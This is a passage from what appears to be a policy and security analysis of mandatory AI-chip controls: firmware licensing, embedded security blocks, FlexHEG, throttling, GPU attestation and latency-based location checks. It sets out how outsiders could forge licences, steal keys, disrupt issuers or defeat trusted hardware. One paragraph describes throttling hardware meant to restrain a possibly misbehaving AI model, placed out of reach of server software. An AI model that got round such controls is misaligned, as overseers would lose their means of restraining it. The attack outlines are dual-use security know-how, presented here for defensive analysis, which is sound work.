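A mandate could still take away the last resort for a flawed control, which is to stop using it. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the MegaRAC flaw, shows that US federal agencies had until 16 July 2025, three weeks after CISA listed the flaw, to apply the vendor's remedy, or to stop using the product if there was none. The owner of a chip with a flawed mandatory control might have no lawful way to stop using the control except to stop using the chip. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting a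 regulator suspend the control in an emergency, although smugglers would benefit too.

### Optional software and hardwired switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, distinguishes optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, from a kill switch built into a chip. It calls the built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

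Part of this distinction matters for security. An owner who can remove a feature can end a hijack without waiting for anyone's help, or avoid the risk entirely by never installing the feature. Whether the feature is hardware or software matters less. A mandatory control in signed firmware would be software that the maker could repair with an update, but the owner could not remove it. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, is also software, but some overseas cloud providers will have to use it.

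User control does not prevent hijacking either, because an intruder can steal the user's password. And some features that users cannot turn off make users safer. The signature check in Nvidia's GPUs, for example, helps protect them from altered firmware.

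## Licences without which a chip stops working

With offline licensing, a chip runs only as long as its current licence lasts, so it can stop without anyone sending it a command. Two US research institutes, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed the idea in January 2024 in broad surveys of possible chip controls. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) turned it into a specific design, his best guess at how to do it quickly. He chose one of the several ways RAND and CNAS had listed to measure a chip's use. Citing CNAS, he expected a version built into new hardware to take two to four years. His own version needs only a firmware update, so he thought it could reach new chips and some already in service within a year.

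Petrie's list of attacks mostly covers owners who want to cheat. Much of what follows about outsiders is therefore inferred from the design, and no attacker is known to have tested it.

### A permit measured in clock cycles

A chip's circuits work in step with a regular electrical signal, and each beat of that signal is a clock cycle. Petrie measured use in cycles because they correspond closely to running time and every AI chip can already count them. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries its own ID number and allows a certain number of cycles. The chip handles it as follows:

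1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example).
3. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a usage meter. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing until it receives a valid one.
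5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence ID prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. Nobody can replace the regulator's public key without the maker's firmware-signing key, because secure boot would reject the altered firmware.

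Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last:

10¹⁵ ÷ 1,700,000,000 ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days

An owner would get licences by sending the regulator a list of device IDs, by email if necessary, so even a data centre with no internet connection could take part. Petrie thought chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might fear bad publicity from refusing one. The chip makers' existing servers could still deliver the licences.

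He also expected owners to prefer licensing to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips. Licensing is safer against outsiders as well, because the chip accepts no shutdown commands. But the chips stop working without a valid licence, so anyone who can interrupt the supply of licences can eventually stop the chips.

### Foster's plan for a licensing law

Shortly before the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting if they lacked a proper licence under the export controls. The bill did not go that far, and a draft even prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

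Foster returned to the idea in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip to pass a licence check before it could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

How the chip checks its licence could matter a great deal to owners. If it checks a stored file, as in Petrie's design, it can start while the issuer's servers are down. If it has to contact a server each time it starts, an outage would stop every chip that restarted during it. Foster's outline does not specify which kind of check the chip would use, or whether an unlicensed chip could still compute on its own without a connection.

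The number of owners at risk would also depend on who needs a licence. O'Gara and colleagues envisage licensing for less trusted users, or for a future in which AI development is dangerous enough to justify it. A law limited to chips in a few countries would leave most lawful owners out of an attacker's reach.

### What a thief could do with each key

Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could forge licences for any chip whose ID they knew. Smugglers would pay for these, and the regulator would lose its power to stop their chips. A lawful owner's chips would keep running, because a forged licence for one chip does not affect any other chip.

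The response to the theft could still hurt lawful owners. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so replacing it means updating every chip. If the regulator stopped using the old key at once, any chip without the update would reject its next licence. If it kept using the old key for three months to give owners time to update, smugglers could run their chips on forged licences during that period. A regulator under political pressure might choose the immediate switch.

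The maker's firmware-signing key is more useful to an attacker. With it, a thief could sign firmware that skips the licence check, which would help smugglers, or firmware that rejects every licence. The thief could also replace the regulator's public key with their own, much as the intruder at Juniper replaced a constant. The chips would then run only on licences that the thief issued, and a criminal could charge for them. Petrie notes that an attacker might not need to steal the key if they could persuade an employee of the maker to add a back door.

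The maker's key already gives this power over chips, but licensing could make recovery harder. Petrie wants owners to raise the chip's version counter after each update, so that nobody can reinstall older firmware that lacks the licence check. If harmful firmware were installed and the counter raised, the owner could not go back to the last good version and would have to wait for the maker to supply a fix.

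### A licence number that is too high

Under Petrie's rule that each licence ID must be higher than the last, a forged licence could harm a lawful owner in one way. This is an inference from the rule and is not in Petrie's list of attacks.

Suppose a chip has used licence 41 and its owner is waiting for 42. A thief with the regulator's key forges a licence for that chip numbered 1,000,000. The chip accepts it and from then on rejects every lower number, including 42. Once the regulator understood the problem, it could issue number 1,000,001. But if the forged number were the largest that the file format allows, the regulator could not issue a higher one. The chip would stop when the forged licence ran out, and only new firmware with a different numbering rule could get it working again. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, because ordinary memory is easier to tamper with. Fuses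 cannot be reset, so the new firmware would also need some unused ones.

Besides the key, the thief would need to identify the right chip in each forged licence and get the licence to that chip, through either the owner's systems or the server that delivers licences. A maker's delivery server would be the better target, because it would supply many owners and might hold the device IDs of their chips.

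Limiting how far the licence number can jump would remove most of the danger. If a chip accepted only numbers up to ten above its last, the forged licence could move it from 41 to 51 at most, and the regulator could recover by issuing 52. The owner's software could also check each number before passing the licence to the chip. Neither measure would help a smuggler. The example supports the premise that complexity hides flaws, since a rule that keeps owners from cheating also gives outsiders a way to attack. This flaw, however, would be easy to fix.

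### Two days without an issuer

An attacker who only wants to stop the supply of licences needs no key. The attacker could knock the issuer's servers offline, or encrypt its computers and demand a ransom, as criminals do to ordinary companies. A software fault at the issuer would have the same effect on owners.

Suppose every chip in a data centre uses 6.8-day licences, renewals are spread evenly over time, and no chip has a spare. During a two-day outage, the chips due for renewal in those two days would stop:

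2 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 29%

An outage of 6.8 days would stop all the chips. With 100,000 H100s at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, a two-day outage would cost about $1.9 million in lost rent, because the chips would stop gradually. A shutdown command that stopped them all at the start would cost $13.2 million over the same two days. The harm from the outage could exceed the lost rent if a single training run needed the whole fleet.

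Renewal dates may not be evenly spaced, and an operator who installed every licence on the same morning could lose the whole fleet if the outage fell on renewal day. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off. An intruder who had broken into the servers' management controllers could therefore force restarts during the outage and stop chips that had days left on their licences.

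Storing spare licences on each chip solves most of this problem. With one spare and no restarts, the first chip would stop only after an outage of 6.8 days. With four spares, a chip could run for 27 to 34 days without a new licence from the issuer, depending on how much of its current licence was left, and few attackers could keep an issuer offline for that long.

A smuggled chip with four spare licences would also run for about a month after the regulator cut it off. To keep owners from building up large stocks, Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The regulator must still decide how many spares to allow, which depends on what the licences are for. If a chip works for five years, an extra month is under 2% of its life, so a stock that size would do little to help smugglers. But Petrie also wants regulators to be able to withhold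 licences if an AI system turns out to have very dangerous capabilities, and a month's delay could then be far too long.

The hardware may force a compromise on licence length. Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 bits would need licences of about 18 days to last five years. A two-day outage would then stop only 11% of a fleet without spares, but the regulator would have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to stop.

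### Thousands of checks on every chip

If a chip has only one licence check in its firmware, an attacker has only that check to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small checking circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right at a junction. To use a chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

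Each block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number alone. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers up. Because the numbers are random and need no particular order, a forged licence cannot use up later numbers, as it could in the firmware design.

But an owner can no longer store licences for later, since nobody can sign a reply to a random number before the block produces it. If a data centre lost power while the issuer was offline, none of its chips could start again until the issuer came back. Under the firmware design, chips with a spare licence would restart normally. To deal with lost connections, Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and preparing other routes, such as satellite links or carrying the data on a storage device. Carrying the data is realistic, because at 16 bytes for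 each random number, 100,000 chips with a thousand blocks each would produce 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. These measures help chips that are already running much more than chips that have just lost power.

The issuer would also have to sign licences at a very high rate. To estimate how often random numbers might repeat, Petrie assumed a thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block each day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A key used that often has to sit in machines that are always running and connected to other systems, which makes premises 2 and 3 of the key-escrow argument more relevant here than in a scheme with weekly or monthly permits. If one signature covered all the blocks on a chip, the load would fall a thousandfold.

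### How many signatures a licence should need

Both of Petrie's designs could require several organisations to sign each licence. One possible rule, mentioned in the 2024 paper, is that two-thirds of the approved regulators must sign. Requiring several signatures makes licences harder to forge, but it can also make genuine ones harder to issue.

Suppose there are three signers, and thieves have an independent 5% chance of getting each one's key. If a licence needs two signatures, thieves can forge one when they have two of the keys or all three:

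3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

Now suppose that each signer is also out of action 5% of the time, again independently. If a licence needs all three signatures, one absent signer is enough to prevent it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The other arrangements work out as follows:

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge a licence | Share of the time when nobody can get one |
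|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 5% | 5% |
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three signers protects better than a single signer against both forgery and interruptions in the supply of licences. Requiring all three protects best against forgery, but forgery is mainly the regulator's problem. Owners need a steady supply of licences, and requiring all three makes an interruption nearly three times as likely as with a single signer. Stored licences would reduce the harm, because a missing signer would usually return before the stock ran out.

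A control that accepts shutdown commands calls for the opposite choice. A forged command stops the chips directly, while a missing signature only delays the regulator, so owners would be safest if every signer had to agree. Requiring more signatures doesn't always make permits safer in the same way.

The table's figures also hold only if the signers fail independently. If they all bought the same signing equipment, and there were a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed every key at once, the risk of forgery would be about 1.7% when two of three signatures are required and 1.0% when all three are, so most of the benefit of requiring the third signature would disappear.

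Some signers might also refuse on purpose. If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *k* signers acting together can issue whatever they like, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block everything. If five governments hold keys and four must sign, two of them could block all licences. If only three must sign, it would take three to block licences and three to misuse the system. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising the number needed for misuse lowers the number needed to block by the same amount. Using different keys for different batches of chips, which Petrie recommends in the 2025 paper, does not have this drawback. If a hundred thousand chips are divided into 20 batches, one stolen key affects 5,000 of them.

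### Rules that rival governments would sign

Blocking by a hostile signer matters most for FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), a design meant for agreements between countries that distrust each other. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a sealed enclosure that contains the accelerator and a second, secure processor. All data going in or out passes through the secure processor, which can encrypt or block it. The secure processor's firmware sets the rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and an agreed number of parties must sign each new version.

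FlexHEG's secure processor could require an update every three months or so and stop the accelerator if none arrived. This would work like a quarterly licence, except that an update contains code, while an ordinary licence contains only a number of cycles. Attackers who gained control of enough signatures could forge an update that disabled the chips, so forged updates are as dangerous to owners as blocked ones.

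Petrie and colleagues propose opening the code to public inspection and letting a chip's owner compile it to confirm that it matches the signed version. They also propose that the processor send nothing out without the owner's permission. Requiring consent protects strongly against secret data collection but less well against a bad update, because an owner who rejects an update has at most three months before the chip stops working.

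Their best answer to that problem is a basic set of rules that any chip could always return to, whatever the signers did later. The suggested set limits only how many chips can work together. An owner could return to it if an update was hostile or blocked. A company running many small jobs would hardly be affected, but one training a large model on 100,000 chips would have to stop. This limits the value of blackmail, since an attacker could threaten only the largest projects.

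A permanent fallback creates a security risk because rollback protection could not apply to it, so no update could retire a fallback version with a serious flaw. The designers would need to keep it very small, check it with unusual care, and store it where a malicious update could not erase it.

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some form of FlexHEG was feasible but unsure how secure it could be. They were building a prototype from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not claim it would meet all the security requirements. Petrie wrote or co-wrote all three of the designs discussed so far and worked on the report by O'Gara and colleagues, so these texts come from a small, overlapping group who favour developing such controls.

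### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), from a team at Princeton University, describes a milder control. Ma and Forzani object that a full shutdown interrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Their control is meant to restrain an AI model that may be misbehaving, so it has to act while the chip is running.

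The study simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and restricted the parts of its memory system that supply data to the arithmetic units. The four most effective controls were the size, delay and bandwidth of the L2 cache (a shared store of recently used data) and the speed at which each core can reach its own local memory. Cutting a resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%. The effect varied with the task. A smaller cache greatly slowed a language model when it was reading a prompt but hardly affected it when it was writing the answer, while a longer delay greatly slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading.

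The chip could trigger the slowdown itself, or a trusted authority could trigger it with a signed message. A thief with the authority's key could send the same command to lawful owners' chips. Software on the server could not access the controls, which would prevent an AI model from turning them off but would also prevent the owner from doing so.

An 80% slowdown of 100,000 H100s would waste about $5.3 million of rental value a day, compared with $6.6 million for a complete stop. The operator would notice either one. A 5% slowdown might look like the result of inefficient software or a badly tuned network, and it would still waste about $330,000 a day, or $120 million a year. A foreign state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry might prefer that to a stoppage. Disabling a machine is usually easier to detect than reading secret data on it, but the difference is smaller if the control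 can slow the chip by degrees. A designer could make such slowdowns easier to detect by having the chip report its current setting to the owner in a signed message.

A licence scheme is much safer if it throttles chips after their licences expire instead of stopping them suddenly. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software already slows down in stages when its licence expires. If an AI chip ran at 80% speed for the first week after expiry, the two-day outage in the earlier example would cost about $390,000 instead of $1.9 million. A smuggler would also get that extra week of use.

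### Repairing a chip that nobody can alter

The firmware design is the weakest of these designs against a determined smuggler, and Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat it. It is also the easiest to repair, because if somebody hijacked the licence system, the maker could sign new firmware with a different public key, a different numbering rule or no licence check at all, and owners could install it within days.

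In the embedded design, the public keys are part of the circuit itself, so no one can change them after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. If a thief copied the matching private key, the regulator could not make existing chips stop accepting it. Petrie also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places with strong physical security. However, each additional backup gives thieves another place to steal the keys from.

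Petrie lists theft and destruction separately, but a criminal might try to combine them. Someone who copied the keys and then destroyed the issuer's copies would have the only means of keeping those chips running. This would be like the change of keys in Anderson and Fuloria's electricity-meter scenario, except that an electrician can bypass a meter by hand, while the security blocks are designed so that nobody can bypass them. Petrie points out that defenders usually have to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that thousands of independent blocks reverse this. A lawful owner trying to rescue a hijacked chip would have to get past the same thousands of blocks as a smuggler.

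Defences against tampering cause a similar problem. The FlexHEG enclosure would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator if someone tried to open it, so a technician could not repair what was inside. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip would cancel the rest of its licence if its usage meters gave different readings, and some of the embedded blocks might reset their allowance if they detected electrical interference. In each case, the owner would lose a working chip or several days of permission to use one if the sensor gave a false alarm or an intruder set it off deliberately. Most of these attacks would need someone at the machine, such as a bribed employee.

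The 2025 paper does require that nobody be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work. It recommends auditing the finished design and taking apart a sample of chips to compare them with it, as a guard against back doors planted during design or manufacture. These checks could catch a planted flaw but would not help if keys were lost. One remedy, which Anderson and Fuloria suggested for meters, would be to build in a second public key from the start and keep its private half offline unless the first private key were lost. Somebody would then have to guard the reserve key for as long as the chips were in use.

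## Attestation and what its failure would expose

Attestation only produces a signed statement about a chip's identity and firmware. Unlike a licence, it doesn't control whether the chip can run, so an attacker can't stop a chip just by breaking its attestation. The owner faces less direct risks from what outsiders can learn from the statements and from software that won't run without a valid one.

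### A random number and a signed answer

The party that requests the statement is called the verifier. It might be a program on the customer's rented machine or a service from a company such as Nvidia or Intel. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the exchange for Hopper GPUs. In outline, it works like this:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce.
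2. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU. A control processor on the GPU returns fingerprints of its firmware, called measurements, in a signed report that includes the nonce.
3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate and follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root, checking that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
4. It uses the GPU's certificate to check the signature on the report.
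5. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are Nvidia's own fingerprints of its genuine releases.

The measurements cover the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board that starts the GPU. The IETF, an internet standards body, says on its wiki that anyone can download the reference values from a public Nvidia server, which also has them for network cards and switches. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes an identical process for a single Blackwell GPU. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the newer Rubin generation among the GPUs with confidential computing.

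The nonce prevents anyone from recording a genuine answer and replaying it later. In an example with the toy RSA numbers used earlier, 33 and 3 are public, and the secret 7 is a chip's device key. The chip's firmware has the fingerprint 9, and on Monday the verifier sends the nonce 5. The chip adds them to get 14 (a real chip would hash them together), computes 14⁷, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 20. The verifier computes 20³ = 8,000, divides by 33, gets the remainder 14 and accepts the answer. On Tuesday somebody replaces the firmware and replays Monday's answer. But Tuesday's nonce is 8, so the remainder should be 17. Monday's answer still gives 14, so the verifier rejects it.

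The only command the GPU receives during attestation is to answer. In confidential computing mode, a GPU accepts work only after it is set to a "ready" state, and passing attestation does not do this automatically. Nvidia says the user, or the software that manages the machines, has to set it separately. Google Cloud tells its customers to do this after every reboot. Outside confidential computing mode, the GPU does not need this step.

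### Counting another company's chips

A GPU's device key never changes, so anyone with two of its reports and their certificates can tell that they came from the same chip. The verifier's results also identify the chip. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, they include the GPU's model, a unique identifier, its driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

An outsider could learn something from this without breaking into anything. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a front company to rent 1,000 GPUs from a cloud provider one week and 1,000 the next, and 10 identifiers turn up both times. If the provider assigns GPUs at random, the first batch was about 1% of its stock, which gives an estimate of:

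1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 GPUs

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. With only ten repeats, the true number could easily be a third higher or lower than the estimate, but that may be accurate enough to be useful to a spy.

Someone who stole a verification log could learn how many chips a company has, when it adds new ones and which firmware each one runs. An attacker who knew of a flaw in one driver release could pick out the machines that still used it. The latest version of Nvidia's attestation results can also list a GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs, which might show how the owner has wired its cluster. The owner would probably never learn of the theft, because it would not affect the chips.

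An owner that runs its own verifier may still reveal part of its fleet. Intel offers a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs, but it gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. Each status query identifies the certificate being checked, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, so a record of the queries would be a partial list of active chips.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless chip controls could increase government surveillance and expose trade secrets. Some of this exposure is avoidable. A cloud provider could verify the GPUs itself and give each customer a different alias for the same chip. This would defeat the counting trick, but customers would have to trust the provider's verification. A regulator looking for smuggled chips needs a stable identity for each chip, so its log would still be worth stealing, but the log would not need to include firmware versions.

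### How a statement becomes a permit

Nvidia calls attestation "the gatekeeper" for confidential computing. At present the customer or the data centre controls the check and can decide what to do if it fails. A mandate could take that decision away from them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location attestation could help find diverted chips and deactivate them in countries under export controls. If firmware refused to compute without a recent successful check, a failed or missed check could halt the owner's chips, just as an expired licence could.

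This permit would depend on three certificate chains that Nvidia's verifier checks, one for the GPU, one for the driver's reference values and one for the VBIOS's reference values. Attestation can fail if a certificate in any of them expires or Nvidia revokes it. To stop 100,000 GPUs through their individual certificates, an attacker would have to get all 100,000 revoked, or one above them in the chain. Revoking the certificate for one driver's reference values might make attestation fail on every machine that runs that driver. This is an inference from Nvidia's list of checks, and nobody is known to have tried it. Owners could recover by switching to another driver, as long as a different certificate covered its reference values.

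An attacker could get a chip falsely revoked by breaking into the system that issues certificates or by deceiving its staff. An attacker who stole the key that signs status replies could also falsely report any chip as revoked. Without that key, the attacker could still knock the status server offline, which would stop the chips if the verifier rejected any chip whose status it couldn't check. If the verifier accepted such chips instead, smugglers could keep a revoked chip in use by blocking access to the server.

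Ordinary errors could also stop work. Suppose one check in 10,000 fails by mistake, and a training run needs all of its 1,000 GPUs to pass. The chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An engineer today would simply repeat the check. Firmware that enforced the result would have to allow for retries too.

Nvidia's system already has a milder form of revocation, in which the company places a certificate on hold and the verifier displays a warning. Under the usual certificate standards, the issuer can later lift a hold. A law could require a hold and a notice period before any permanent revocation. Owners could then contest a mistake before losing the use of their chips, but smugglers would get the same notice.

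### Three attacks on the host processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that keeps a customer's data secret even from whoever runs the machine. As Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. Nvidia's confidential mode combines a TEE on the server's CPU with the GPU. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report before sending the GPU any work.

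In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the CPU side. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which it developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed WireTap at about the same time and TEE.fail four weeks later. All three attacks require physical access to the server's circuit board or memory.

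| Attack | Equipment and time | Processors | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD server processors | Power to read and change data in Intel's protected memory, and sensitive data from AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Third-generation Intel Xeon | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Newer Intel and AMD server processors | On Intel, a key for signing attestation reports; on AMD, a program's signing key |

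The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail*, a summary of their own attack, that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs with simple tools and second-hand parts. According to the Ritual review, one forged report contained measurements that made no sense and still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust.

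TEE.fail also affected GPU attestation, but only through the host CPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's checks while running AI programs with no protection. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU answered the nonce, but the customer relies on protected software on the CPU to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. With a forged CPU report, that software could run unprotected and give false confirmation. The attack did not depend on extracting the GPU's device key, so an attacker still needed a report from a particular GPU to impersonate it.

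Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to stop physical attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM. It did not plan to give either an official vulnerability number, though it said an extra protection on newer Xeon processors could help against Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on *TEE.fail* (2025). According to the Ritual review, AMD also regards physical attacks as out of scope and planned no firmware updates. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future.

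The remaining defence is to keep strangers away from the servers. By 2026 several blockchain services were adding checks that a processor is in a known data centre, or were accepting only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, although the Ritual review said the tools were not yet available. These measures make forgery harder, but they also make processors easier to track because they link each one's identity to a named company or place. They could also be circular, because the location checks proposed for AI chips themselves rely on attestation. CSIS notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act includes no method for verifying a chip's location if its TEE is compromised.

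### Who a forged report deceives

A forged attestation report harms whoever relies on it. A hospital might send patient records to a rented machine whose operator can read them. A regulator might think a chip was running approved firmware when it was not. In the regulator's case, the forger would probably be the chip's holder circumventing the controls, and a lawful owner would lose nothing directly.

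A forger could also frame a lawful owner. If a technician extracted the device key from a GPU in Texas and sold it, a program in another country could answer as that GPU, and the regulator would see one identity in two places. If the regulator suspected smuggling and revoked the certificate, the owner's GPU would stop, provided the chip needs a valid report to run. This is hypothetical, because the signing keys that the 2025 attacks extracted came from CPUs. It would also be slow on a large scale. If each GPU took as long as TEE.fail did on a CPU, extracting 1,000 keys would take 250 hours inside a guarded building.

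Someone who stole the private key behind Nvidia's root certificate could certify any number of nonexistent GPUs, and verifiers could no longer tell a real GPU certified under that root from a program imitating one. The thief still could not install firmware or order a GPU to stop, as long as Nvidia signs its firmware with a different key. The theft would first harm the customers and regulators who rely on attestation reports.

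Owners would suffer mainly during the repair. The device keys would still be secret, so Nvidia could certify them again under a new root, provided it had a reliable list of the public keys in its genuine chips. Until every verifier accepted the new certificates, cloud companies would have trouble renting out GPUs for confidential work. If the law required each GPU to produce a valid report before it could run, the regulator would have to choose between stopping every GPU and accepting reports that might be forged.

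A government might not need to steal the keys used for attestation. The Ritual review speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for every processor they sell, because they need it when they set up the keys, and that a government could secretly order them to hand it over. The review gives no direct evidence that the companies keep this material or that any government has asked for it. If the review is right, a mandate that relied on attestation would give governments another reason to demand the keys.

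Physical attacks can be hard to detect afterwards. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or a government agency could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The Ritual review calls hardware attacks in a large data centre "loud", because somebody has to get past guards, install the equipment on a running machine and retrieve the data, and colleagues may notice. These claims can both be true, since people may notice an attack that leaves no trace on the machine. Ansari argues that chip controls should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to prevent it completely. Evidence of attacks like these would have to come from cameras, seals and entry records, because the attestation report would look normal.

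### What owners gain from checking

Attestation can catch altered firmware that secure boot lets through, such as firmware that a thief has signed with the maker's stolen key. That firmware would pass the signature check, but its fingerprint would not match any of the maker's reference values. To pass both checks, the thief would also need to add a false reference value or take over the part of the GPU that makes the measurements. The attestation results also include version numbers, so an owner can see if somebody has reinstalled an old driver with a known flaw.

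Attestation would not catch a change like the one at Juniper, where the intruder altered the source code before the company released it. The chip maker would calculate its reference values from the altered version, so every chip running it would pass. Nvidia's GPU attestation report also does not cover the server's management controller, so an intruder who had taken over that controller could cut the power to a GPU that had just passed every check.

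Running these checks can reduce an owner's attack surface if the owner uses the results to remove outdated firmware, although the verifier is one more program to protect. None of this requires a mandate. If 50 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 fail, the owner can take those 50 out of service, look for the cause and keep the rest running. If the firmware itself enforced the result, it would stop a healthy GPU after a mistaken revocation, just as it would stop a compromised one.

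## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A signed attestation report can show which chip answered, but not where it is. Location verification checks the chip's location by timing its signed replies to landmark servers.

### How far a signal can travel in ten milliseconds

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond (ms). If a reply arrives 10 ms after the server sent its challenge, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

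This assumes that the whole route is fibre. Radio signals, and lasers between satellites, travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler might arrange such a link, so a careful verifier has to use the higher speed. The same 10 ms then puts the chip within 1,500 km. Most chips will be much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays.

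The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 ms, only 6 ms are left for travel and the chip must be within 900 km. But the server can subtract those 4 ms only if its operators are certain that nobody could make the chip sign faster. Otherwise the server has to count the full 10 ms as travel.

A regulator needs a more precise location check when a chip is near a border. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore is enough to show that a chip is not in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under 1 ms. Near a border, the servers have to be close to the data centres they check. A worldwide scheme might therefore need many servers, and somebody would have to protect each one.

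### Delay can be added but not removed

An outsider on the network between the chip and the server can delay the chip's reply, but cannot make the chip seem nearer to the server than the speed of light allows. The exception is a thief who has extracted the chip's device key and can answer in its place from somewhere else, as with the forged attestation reports.

Interference can prevent a regulator from verifying a lawful chip's location. Suppose a chip near Singapore normally replies in 5 ms, and the regulator accepts any time under 13 ms as proof that the chip is outside China. If an intruder adds a 10 ms delay, the reply takes 15 ms, and the chip could be up to 2,250 km away, far enough to be in Hainan. The regulator can no longer confirm that the chip is outside China, although the longer reply time doesn't prove that it has moved.

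The owner has one big advantage, which is that a single quick reply settles the matter. If the server tries 20 times and an intruder manages to slow 90% of the replies at random, the chance that all 20 are slow is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

With 100 tries the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. The intruder has to delay nearly everything, for example by controlling or flooding the data centre's only connection, and the operator would probably notice. A group inside a telecom carrier, as Salt Typhoon was, would be well placed to cause such delays. A second connection through a different carrier would be a good defence.

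All this holds only if the verifier treats each reply time as an upper limit on distance. Some systems instead estimate the distance from the delay, and an outsider can mislead those. Suppose servers A and B are 2,000 km apart and a chip sits on the line between them, 500 km from A. At fibre speed it replies to A in 5 ms and to B in 15 ms. If an outsider adds 10 ms to the replies to A, the estimate puts the chip 1,500 km from both servers, about 1,100 km to one side of the line and possibly in another country. A verifier that used upper limits would conclude only that the chip was within 1,500 km of each server, which is still true.

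### The software, the servers and the record

An outsider could attack a location check in three places. One is the reporting software on the owner's machine, which passes the server's challenge to the chip and returns the signed answer. Someone who took over this software could suppress or delay the answers, but interfering with the network would have the same effect. The greater danger is that the software may run with administrator rights, in which case an intruder who doctored an update could do anything an administrator can, including stopping the GPUs. The intruder would gain very little if the software could only pass on challenges and replies.

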